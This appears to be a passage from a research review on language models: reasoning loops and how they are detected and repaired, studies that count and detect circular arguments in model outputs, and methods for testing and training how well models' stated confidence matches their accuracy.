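Numerical loops seem to begin differently. Duan and colleagues suggest that they can start when a calculation with naturally repeating digits fills the recent text with repetition, even without an impasse or a burst of doubt.

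### Predicting a loop before it starts

If statement loops have warning signs, a program could stop the model early. Duan and colleagues tried this with the cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which detects a lasting change in a series of measurements. For each sentence, a classifier computes a score, x, from the average hidden state. A positive score means that the state resembles those found in loops. The program then keeps a running total, S:

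> new S = max(0, old S + x − r)

Here r is the average score in traces without loops, so an ordinary sentence adds roughly nothing to S, while a run of suspicious sentences makes S grow. The program raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, so a single odd sentence doesn't trigger it.

Suppose r is −1, the threshold is 3, and the alarm requires three sentences in a row.

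| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, x | −1.2 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Running total, S | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

The second sentence has a positive score, but the third brings the total back down. The total keeps rising from the fourth sentence on. It passes 3 at the fifth sentence, and the alarm goes off at the seventh.

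Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight models, using roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces. It predicted 64 to 76 percent of the loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before the verbatim repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of the normal traces.

That many false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use, where loops are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces loop. At the rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (74 percent of loops predicted and 24 percent of normal traces wrongly flagged), the program would predict 37 loops but also interrupt 228 normal traces, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. The false alarm rate might be lower on easier questions, but the paper reports it only for LoopBench.

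The researchers also tried to end loops by inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." When they inserted it after a statement loop had started, between 58 and 82 percent of the traces ended within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. Inserting it at the early warning instead raised each model's rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four traces out of 50. But the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a model that is told to stop may guess.

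Detecting a loop that is already in the text is easier. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), classifiers using the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models recognised repetitive traces with 87 to 91.5 percent accuracy. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with its judgment.

### Loops as a result of imperfect learning

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, which starts with training. They gave nine open reasoning models 60 AIME problems and collected 20 responses to each at several temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token passage appeared in it at least 20 times.

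This test is strict because a looser one also flags harmless repetition. When the researchers looked for passages of 10 that appeared 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4 to 49 percent. Nearly all of the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a mathematical expression that the model had to reuse.

At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, all nine models looped. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, the smallest model looped 76 percent of the time and the largest 37 percent. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest.

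Developers trained OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student model, on reasoning traces written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30 percent of its responses overall, compared with 4 percent for the teacher. A perfect copy of the teacher would have looped only as often as the teacher did. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

They show how this could happen with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time. The student can't tell the correct step from four others that look similar, so the best it can learn is to divide the 70 percent equally:

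> probability of each possible step = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14
>
> probability of going back = 0.3

Going back is now the single most likely option. At a temperature of 0, the teacher would always have moved on, but the student always goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again.

Pipis and colleagues tested this by training small models on the artificial task of finding a goal at the end of one of five branches. At a temperature of 0, the models kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, which made the correct one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

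In a second version, no step was especially hard to learn, because the training examples chose among the branches equally often. The models still learned slight preferences, and these tended to persist from one visit to the next. At a temperature of 0, they tried their most visited branch almost 12 times on average. This resembles a trace in which OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in a divisibility problem, noticed a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the small models after fixing a technical error.)

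The artificial task shows that learning errors can cause loops, but not how many loops in real models they explain. For a more direct test, the researchers cut off one of the student's traces just before its final loop and had each model continue it five times. Only the student looped, and it did so every time. In another trace, they cut after the student had repeated itself for a long time, and the teacher looped as well in all five attempts. So the text already written can make even a model that rarely loops repeat itself, which fits the self-reinforcement that Duan and colleagues describe, although two traces are not much evidence.

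The two Phi-4 reasoning models don't fit either account well. They looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Often they had already found the answer but endlessly repeated that they were about to write it down, so being stuck on the mathematics can't have caused those loops.

### What a higher temperature repairs

At a temperature of 0, a model that reaches the same situation with the same probabilities makes the same choice again. A higher temperature gives less likely tokens a chance, so the model may break out of the loop. On LoopBench, this worked much better for statements than for digits. These are the percentages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

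| Temperature | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.64 | 61.43 | 92.07 |
| 0.6 | 17.14 | 44.86 | 62.00 |
| 1.0 | 14.86 | 3.86 | 18.71 |

Duan and colleagues also let the model choose among more tokens at the higher temperatures, so temperature may not account for the whole change. Raising the temperature also doesn't help every model. Phi-4-reasoning's rate of numerical loops rose from 19.71 percent at the lowest temperature to 38.86 percent at the highest.

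Even when a higher temperature removes the loops, it doesn't correct what the model learned. In the example with five similar steps, a student at a temperature of 1 takes the correct step only 14 percent of the time, while the teacher takes it 70 percent of the time. The student will probably reach the goal eventually, but only after many detours. In a version of the artificial task with similar probabilities, the small model needed 67.4 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the length limit about 72 percent of the time, while a perfect learner nearly always would.

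Where the models had only slight preferences among equally good branches, raising the temperature increased accuracy from 44 percent to about 99 percent, and at a temperature of 1 the paths were as short as a perfect learner's. A higher temperature therefore seems to work well against small errors in the probabilities but not large ones. The AIME results fit this, since at high temperatures the OpenThinker students rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

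Penalising repeated text directly can also do harm. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that a method called DRY lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points. DRY makes a token less likely if it would continue a repeated sequence, with a penalty that grows with the sequence's length. Replacing this with a penalty based on the number of repetitions preserved accuracy, and only 1 of 1,800 structured responses ran to the length limit, but lists contained fewer new items.

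Another option is to end the trace at a fixed length and make the model answer. Twist and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of CodeReason-7B by almost 20 percentage points. The best limit differed between models, and several still benefited from more reasoning on harder programming problems.

### When rechecking becomes a loop

A model that writes "Wait, let me check that" may be about to find a mistake, so stopping it at the word "Wait" could remove useful work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of repeated reasoning. In effective reflection, a limited number of checks or corrections helps solve the problem. In excessive reflection, the model keeps returning to similar points and adds little. In persistent looping, it repeats identical text until it runs out of space.

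*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that about 85 to 95 percent of rechecks confirmed earlier reasoning without changing an intermediate result or the final answer. The paper treats most of these rechecks as wasted. Some probably are, but a recheck can be worthwhile even when it finds no error, because the model can't predict which rechecks will find one.

A better sign of a loop is that the model repeatedly resumes from a step it has already rejected, which is how *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a reasoning loop. By that definition, trying the same failed approach again is a loop even if the wording changes, but rechecking a doubtful calculation is not. In failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, 83 percent of the traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model contained such loops when it always chose the most likely token, and 48 percent did when it sampled.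 For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52 and 38 percent.

These rates cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often a model loops in this way and still succeeds. *TRACES* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces on mathematics problems and found more loops, on average, in the incorrect ones. The loops didn't necessarily cause the errors, since a model is also more likely to loop on a problem it can't solve.

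A loop rate doesn't measure repetition in the answers that users read, because a model can still write a short, correct answer after leaving a loop, and may produce no answer if it stays in one.

It can't measure circular arguments either. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that the usual measures of repetition examine the text of a trace but not how each step depends on earlier ones, which is where a circular argument goes wrong. Qwen3-32B's reasoning about the twelve people had a different fault, which would have weakened the argument just as much if the model had written it only once. It assumed that a puzzle has only one solution, which was false here, but it didn't assume its own conclusion.

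## Annotation studies of arguments that assume their conclusion

To identify an argument that assumes its own conclusion, a reader has to work out which statements support which others, and whether each has any support of its own. Some studies count how often models write circular arguments. Others test whether models recognise them, or whether models abandon a correct answer after reading one. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

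### A reason that adds nothing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle required the conclusion of a deduction to differ from its premises and to follow because of them. An argument that begs the question doesn't meet this requirement, although it can be valid and have a true conclusion.

Suppose a user asks whether a certain heater is safe to leave on overnight, and a model replies:

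> Yes. It is safe to leave on overnight because it poses no danger when it runs unattended until morning.

A user who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the reason, because establishing the reason requires first determining whether the heater is safe.

A different reply might be:

> Yes. It switches itself off if it overheats or tips over. So you can safely leave it on overnight.

The last sentence repeats the first but doesn't serve as a reason. The reason is the automatic switch, which the user can check, so the repetition is harmless or at worst a little verbose. Open repetition rarely deceives anyone even when it serves as a reason. Lander University's *Begging the Question* calls an argument with the same words in premise and conclusion the least convincing kind. The first reply about the heater is more likely to mislead because the wording changes between premise and conclusion.

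Evidence can also be mutually supporting without being circular:

> The manufacturer ran the heater for 200 nights without a fault. A consumer group ran its own tests and found no faults either.

Each result makes the other more believable, but each is also supported by its own test. If the user distrusts the manufacturer, the consumer group's result is still evidence. In Descartes's example of the Bible and God, by contrast, each claim is supported only by the other.

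Lander University's *Petitio Principii* distinguishes circular argument, an epistemic fault, from begging the question, a failure in a debate. The annotation studies mostly use both names for one category. A single category is convenient, but annotators often have to guess what the other side in a debate already accepts.

### How often models write circular arguments

The most detailed count, now old, is in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023), which asked models whom or what a word in a short text refers to. In one question, an analyst walks to a cashier because "she" needed to make a deposit. A model correctly answered that "she" is the analyst, but its reason, that the analyst is the one who needed to make a deposit, assumes the answer. A better reason would be that people go to cashiers to make deposits.

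The researchers called reasoning self-contradictory if it was sound but led to a wrong answer, was faulty but led to a right answer, or had steps that contradicted each other. They then sorted the cases by cause. They counted begging the question as one cause of faulty reasoning behind a right answer, even though a circular argument doesn't contradict itself. Two of the researchers labelled the same 200 explanations, with an agreement of 0.89 (1 is full agreement), and then divided up the rest.

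The main analysis covered GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B. The WinoBias questions in the table come in two versions, one where the right answer fits a social stereotype and one where it contradicts the stereotype. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and questions | Self-contradictory | Begging the question, as a share of these | As a share of all explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
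| GPT-3.5, fits stereotype | 196 of 353 | 80.0% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, against stereotype | 129 of 353 | 67.1% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5, WinoGrande | 90 of 357 | 62.4% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, fits stereotype | 113 of 353 | 72.0% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B, against stereotype | 163 of 353 | 28.2% | 13% |

The table omits Mistral's result on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions, because the paper reports identical shares for Mistral and GPT-3.5, which is probably a copying error.

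The rates in the last column are minimums, because Liu and colleagues did not count circular explanations of wrong answers. The rates probably don't apply to other kinds of answer, because the models gave their answers before their reasons, and the questions were so easy that a person might also struggle to say more than "because it was the analyst who needed to". A newer model, Claude 3 Opus, produced far less self-contradictory reasoning in a smaller trial with the same kind of prompt (2 to 10 percent, compared with 18 to 32 percent for GPT-3.5). The researchers therefore left it out of the closer analysis, so the study has no rate of circular explanations for it.

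Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, studied arguments instead of explanations. They asked models to argue an assigned side on 100 topics. The models were ChatGPT, Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B and a version of Llama-2 that received relevant passages from Wikipedia. In a second round, the prompt defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid fallacies. GPT-4 judged the arguments. The figures are percentages of all arguments.

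| Model | Any fallacy | Circular | Any fallacy, with warning | Circular, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 21 | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama-2 with Wikipedia | 37 | 12 | 19 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 21 | 18 | 2 |
| Llama-2 | 55 | 29 | 21 | 5 |

More than half of the fallacious arguments by Mistral and by Llama-2 without Wikipedia were circular, but only a seventh of ChatGPT's were. The warning worked especially well against circular arguments, and the drop in these accounts for 19 of the 20 percentage points by which Mistral's total fell. The models could evidently avoid most circular arguments when told to, so the high rates reflect their default behavior more than their ability. ChatGPT's drop from three circular arguments to none could easily be chance.

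Training had a similar effect. Mouchel and colleagues trained Llama-2 and Mistral on about 2,000 short example arguments. On 400 test topics, GPT-4 labelled 1 percent of Llama-2's arguments and 0.75 percent of Mistral's as circular. About a third of the arguments still contained some fallacy, usually a generalisation from too little evidence. On 100 topics from another debate collection, the trained Llama-2's rate of circular arguments was 4 percent.

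All these rates depend on GPT-4's labels. Crowd workers who saw a label usually agreed with it, but when three workers each chose their own, most of them agreed in only 47 percent of cases. The researchers also deliberately restricted the study to short arguments, and the training examples had 5 to 20 words. A model with so little space may restate its position instead of defending it.

In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 455 problems from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medallists or people with doctoral training, assessed the proofs. No model got more than 3.8 percent fully right, and the evaluators labelled the faults in the rest using six categories, one of which was begging the question. This fault was more common in geometry than in the other subjects, which the researchers attribute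 to geometry relying more on logical statements than on algebra.

The most frequent fault in four of the five models was inventing facts. Another common fault was proposing a step without justifying it, often with a phrase like "It is easy to show that". This can be hard to tell from begging the question, since a proof that skips its crucial step as easy may be assuming most of what it should prove. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

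### Newer error lists without a circular category

More recently, in *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models answer questions using supplied passages, and people then labelled 2,044 individual steps from 437 of the resulting reasoning traces. A step counts as unfaithful if it contradicts the passages or makes a claim that they don't support. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 percent still ended in the right answer. The researchers had picked traces on which judge models disagreed, so this percentage can't be generalised to all traces.

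GRACE has eight types of error, including "reversed reasoning". In one example, a passage said that a group must be united to have political impact, but Llama-3.1-8B wrote that being unable to unite is necessary for such impact. This gets the logical relationship backwards, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Circular reasoning is a different error, since the conclusion of a circular argument does follow, but only because the argument already assumes it.

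Pham and colleagues derived the eight types by having a model describe errors in its own words and then grouping more than 30,000 descriptions. The absence of a circular type is only weak evidence that circular steps are rare, because GRACE's definition would miss many of them. If the passages support a conclusion, a step that gives the conclusion as its own reason makes no unsupported claim and counts as faithful. If the passages don't support it, an annotator can label the step an overreaching claim.

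Like *GRACE*, *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) does not count circular proofs separately. It lists ten kinds of error in failed proofs, including unsupported inferences and unsupported added assumptions, either of which could cover a circular proof.

No one appears to have published a rate of circular argument in the ordinary long answers of current models. The available counts come from one-sentence explanations, short arguments and olympiad proofs, nearly all by models that have since been replaced. Duan and colleagues report rates of "circular reasoning", but these count loops, not arguments that assume their conclusion. The low rates for Claude 3 Opus and ChatGPT suggest that better models write fewer circular arguments, but neither test involved long answers, in which a premise and the conclusion it restates may be several paragraphs apart.

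### Whether models recognise circular arguments

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a detector. They gave it a definition and six examples of each type of fault, and compared its labels with their own. They scored it with F1, which, as in claim counting, combines precision (the share of its labels that were right) and recall (the share of cases it found). If both were 0.5, F1 would also be 0.5. For begging the question, GPT-4 scored between 0.30 and 0.53 out of 1, depending on the questions and on which model had written the explanations.

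GPT-4 did even worse on most of the other faults. People also found the task difficult. Four computer science students averaged 0.667 at detecting any kind of self-contradictory reasoning in a sample of the WinoBias questions that go against stereotypes. GPT-4 scored 0.522 on GPT-3.5's explanations for these questions. The paper gives no human score for begging the question alone.

A simpler method proved unsuitable for detecting circular arguments. Liu and colleagues removed the stated conclusion from an explanation and had a model answer the question again. If the answer changed, they took this as a sign that the reasoning did not support it. A circular explanation easily passes this test because its premise already contains the answer, even though it offers no independent support for it. In the heater example, someone who reads only that it "poses no danger when it runs unattended until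 morning" will still conclude that it is safe.

In other tests, a model has to name the fallacy in a text. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, give "I am a great leader because I make great leadership decisions" as an example of circular reasoning. GPT-4's average F1 was about 50 out of 100 on a set with 13 types of fallacy and about 80 on an easier set with five. Every text in the harder set contained a fallacy, so GPT-4 did not have to decide whether one was present, as it would when checking an ordinary answer.

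Averages like these can hide how well a model recognises circular arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines fallacy detection with other tasks, such as choosing the unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim, into a single score for reasoning about arguments. A model could improve that score without getting better at spotting circularity.

Current models are fairly good at finding the errors that GRACE does cover. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 81.5 for detecting unfaithful steps and 72.1 for naming the type of error. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5 and 58.4. Detection also depends on the judge's instructions. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 with the list of error types and 68.8 without it. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually did better when they asked about specific faults. A judge that isn't told to look for circular arguments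 may therefore miss some that it could otherwise recognise.

Models can differ in the types of error they describe when they criticise the same reasoning steps. Reversed reasoning made up 25.7 percent of the logical errors that Qwen3.5-27B described and 13.3 percent of those that Gemma-4-31B described.

Pham and colleagues also used step labels in training. When they rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers, its answers improved, but its average score for faithful steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. With an added reward for faithful steps, the score rose to 74.6. However, the added reward would do little to discourage circular steps if GRACE's definition counts them as faithful.

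### Whether a circular argument can change a model's answer

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested resistance to ten kinds of fallacy with a benchmark called LoFa. It has 1,952 questions with definite answers, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test has three stages:

1. The model answers the question, and the test continues only if it is right.
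2. It sees a bare false claim, for example that the most abundant element is silicon (the right answer is oxygen). If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. It sees up to three fallacious arguments for the same claim and answers the question again after each one.

The first two stages remove cases where the model couldn't answer correctly or would have accepted the claim without an argument. The score is the share of the remaining cases in which the model doesn't switch to the wrong answer. Expressing uncertainty counts as not switching.

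Average resistance to circular arguments over the four sets of questions ranged from 70 percent for GPT-3.5 to 93 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. (The paper gives GPT-3.5's average as 74.83 percent, which doesn't match the four results it reports for that model.) GPT-4 scored 89 percent. The Llama models' scores rose with size, from 77 to 83 to 93 percent. Some other fallacies worked much better than circular arguments. The largest Llama model resisted only 29 percent of the time when the arguments exploited a word with two meanings.

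A purely circular argument gives no new reason to change an answer, so an ideal model would resist it every time. But the circular arguments in LoFa also drew on a mixture of true facts and facts that DeepSeek-R1 had made up. A model that changed its answer may have believed the invented evidence and ignored the circular part. The models that wrote the arguments had the same facts available for all ten fallacies, so comparing fallacies is more informative than any single score.

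Shen and colleagues tested the closed models between May and July 2025, and the newest of them was GPT-4, so the results don't show how well current models resist fallacies. On one set of questions, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most kinds of fallacy by 7 to 13 percentage points.

A model can resist a circular argument without detecting the circularity. For example, a model that already assigns a high probability to oxygen as the answer can keep that answer when given a circular argument for silicon, and might write an equally circular argument for oxygen if a user asked it to explain.

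## Testing stated confidence against correct answers

To test a model's calibration, researchers collect many answers, mark them against known solutions, and compare the model's confidence with how often it was right. The result depends on both the model and how they measure its confidence.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90 percent confidence for five of the answers, and four of these are right. It gives 70 percent for the other five, and only one is right.

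The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

> ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × |average confidence − accuracy|)

The vertical bars mean that the sign of the gap doesn't matter. For the ten answers:

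> ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.2| = 0.30

With enough answers, a perfectly calibrated model would score close to 0. This model is overconfident in both groups. Its average confidence is 80 percent and its accuracy is 50 percent.

Its confidence is still useful, because the answers with higher confidence are right much more often. A common measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in eight, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25, or 0.80.

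AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a model can rank its answers well and still be overconfident about all of them. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both ranking and calibration. The table shows how the scores would change if the model gave the same answers with different confidence. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score.

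| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last row has a perfect ECE, but a user couldn't use its confidence scores to decide which answers to trust. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found the same in a simulation with 100,000 questions, described in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They also simulated a method that based its confidence on the question's difficulty and ignored the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it would give equal confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question.

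Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave steady results when the wording of the prompt or answer changed, but they did poorly at assigning different confidence levels to answers with different meanings.

### Words, numbers and probabilities

A language model can express confidence in words, such as "possibly" or "certainly", or as a number, such as 90 percent. It also has an internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer while generating it. Most users never see this probability. Researchers without access to it can sample several answers to the same question and measure how often the answers agree.

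A model generates its stated confidence as text, so neither a number nor a phrase has to match its internal probability, even though the number looks more exact. The internal probability can also be a poor guide to the truth, since a model that has learned a false claim may assign it a probability of 0.95. Stated and internal confidence can therefore agree without either being calibrated.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence ratings of 30 open models with their internal probabilities. The models chose among fixed answers in eight tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Within a task, the ratings correlated with the probabilities at only 0.135 on average.

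The correlation was much stronger, at 0.48, when the researchers first averaged the results for each combination of model, task and prompt. This was largely because instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than other models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between these averages was about zero. Their ratings and probabilities both tended to cluster near the maximum, which left little variation to compare.

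Instruction-tuned models were less well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the others. Cues in the prompt, such as approval or criticism, could raise the stated confidence ratings but did not bring them closer to the internal probabilities.

Confidence is harder to test when it is stated in words rather than numbers, because people disagree about what "probably" means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, let the meaning of each word differ from model to model. A model might use "perhaps" when it is nearly certain. This would mislead people at first, but they could learn to interpret it if the model were consistent.

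The researchers tested 13 models on 11 datasets. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this share over all the sentences with a particular hedge. If "I think" averaged 0.7 in one set of questions, it should average roughly the same in others.

For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were off by only 0.08 and 0.12. But its hedges covered a narrow range of internal confidence, and their order varied from one dataset to another (the average rank correlation was 0.32).

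Some models seemed to keep their hedges in a consistent order, with correlations of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. However, Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and without it the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. These models evidently distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones, but did not distinguish "probably" from "possibly" very consistently. Liu and Cohan had prompted the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so their hedging may differ in ordinary conversation.

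A model's internal probabilities also depend on wording. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested small open models by having them choose the most probable of several statements, such as that a person died in Afghanistan or in Iran. With one phrasing, Gemma 3 12B had a calibration error of 0.193 on a variant of ECE. The error fell to 0.053 when the researchers used five phrasings and lowered the confidence if the answers differed. They also added "possibly" or "certainly" to the statements. Expressions of doubt had little effect on the smaller models' probabilities, but the larger models' probabilities began to reflect them.

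### Asking a model how sure it is

Older models often gave almost the same confidence score whether their answers were right or wrong. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), twelve models had an average confidence of 76.1 percent when they were right and 74.4 percent when they were wrong. GPT-3.5 was overconfident, with an average confidence of 82.3 percent and an accuracy of 49 percent, while GPT-4o was underconfident, at 63 percent and 73.8 percent. Even so, GPT-4o's confidence was only about five points lower when it was wrong than when it was right.

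Two newer models did much better on general knowledge. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a short answer and a confidence score together. On 99 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and the ECE was below 0.05 for both. The questions were fairly easy for these models. DeepSeek got only nine wrong and Sonnet eight, so the AUROC figures depend on very few errors.

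The researchers also showed each model its answer again and asked for the probability that it was true. DeepSeek's scores still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920, but the model was underconfident. Its scores averaged 77.6 percent, while 90.9 percent of its answers were right.

The wording of this second request affected the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues also tried a paraphrase, and a version that asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. All three versions should give the same result. If a program showed users an answer without further checks whenever the stated confidence was at least 80 percent, changing the prompt alone would have reversed that decision for 4 to 9 percent of the answers, depending on the model and the wording.

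Agreement between repeated answers was a weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three additional answers repeated the mistake. This is another reason not to treat Liu and Cohan's sampling measure as a measure of truth.

Faulty answer keys can make a model look overconfident, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong counts as a confident error. The original scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers to 100 questions as wrong. When Meyer and colleagues inspected them, they found that four were right, and they dropped another question because its answer was disputed. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. They inspected only the apparent errors, so any wrong answers that matched the key would still count as right.

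### Before and after a task

People are often overconfident too, so it helps to test them on the same tasks. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and models predict football results and Oscar winners, answer trivia questions and play a version of Pictionary. In the Pictionary task, each player guessed what 20 sketches showed. They predicted their score after a short practice round and estimated it again at the end, without seeing the right answers. They also rated their confidence in each guess, which the researchers used to calculate the AUROC.

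| Player | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 | 0.74 |

People and ChatGPT began with similar predictions and did about equally well. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates slightly, while ChatGPT raised its estimate by almost three sketches. Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average but estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

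Gemini's AUROC was nevertheless close to that of people, so it tended to be more confident in its few right guesses than in its wrong ones. This AUROC is uncertain because Gemini made only about 28 right guesses in 600. ChatGPT is a better example, because its AUROC was almost as high as people's even though it overestimated its score by more than three sketches.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models lack this experience. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's article about the study, that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations". That describes the drawing game well, but not all the tasks.

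In one trivia test with 22 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 14.11 right answers, got 16.16 and then estimated that it had got 15.06. It was underconfident both times, but its second estimate was closer. People predicted 11.15, got 11.52 and then estimated 9.69. That last estimate was below the 11 they could expect from guessing, because each question had only two options. In another trivia test, people's estimates moved closer to their score, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Cash and colleagues collected the last of these data in March 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would compare with people.

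### An attempt to train better confidence

If a model's internal states contain better information about its errors than its stated confidence does, training might teach it to use that information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Before training, the model answered 57.2 percent of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of the 1,000. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above the chance level of 0.5. A measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token reached 0.701, and a simple classifier using the model's internal states reached 0.805.

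Cacioli preregistered the experiment, which means publishing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the results. The plan was as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 other trivia questions.
2. Convert the number of right answers into a target, from 5 percent confidence for none to 95 percent for all ten.
3. Keep only the questions for which the model's most common answer was right.
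4. Train the model to write that answer with the target confidence.

The training failed, lowering AUROC to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. The third step, meant to avoid training on wrong answers, removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Most of the remaining targets were 95 percent, so the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt.

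Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so practising the format had not produced the improvement. But this second attempt was not in the preregistered plan, and Cacioli describes it as exploratory.

The new confidence scores were also crude, because the model almost always wrote either 5 or 95 percent. It was right 22.3 percent of the time when it wrote 5 percent and 77.1 percent of the time when it wrote 95 percent. It was therefore underconfident at the low score and overconfident at the high one, with an ECE of about 0.18. The model had learned to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, but not to give accurate probabilities.

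Accuracy on the trivia questions again fell by about 7.5 points. It had fallen by almost the same amount when all the training answers were correct, so the wrong answers in the second training set probably weren't the main cause.

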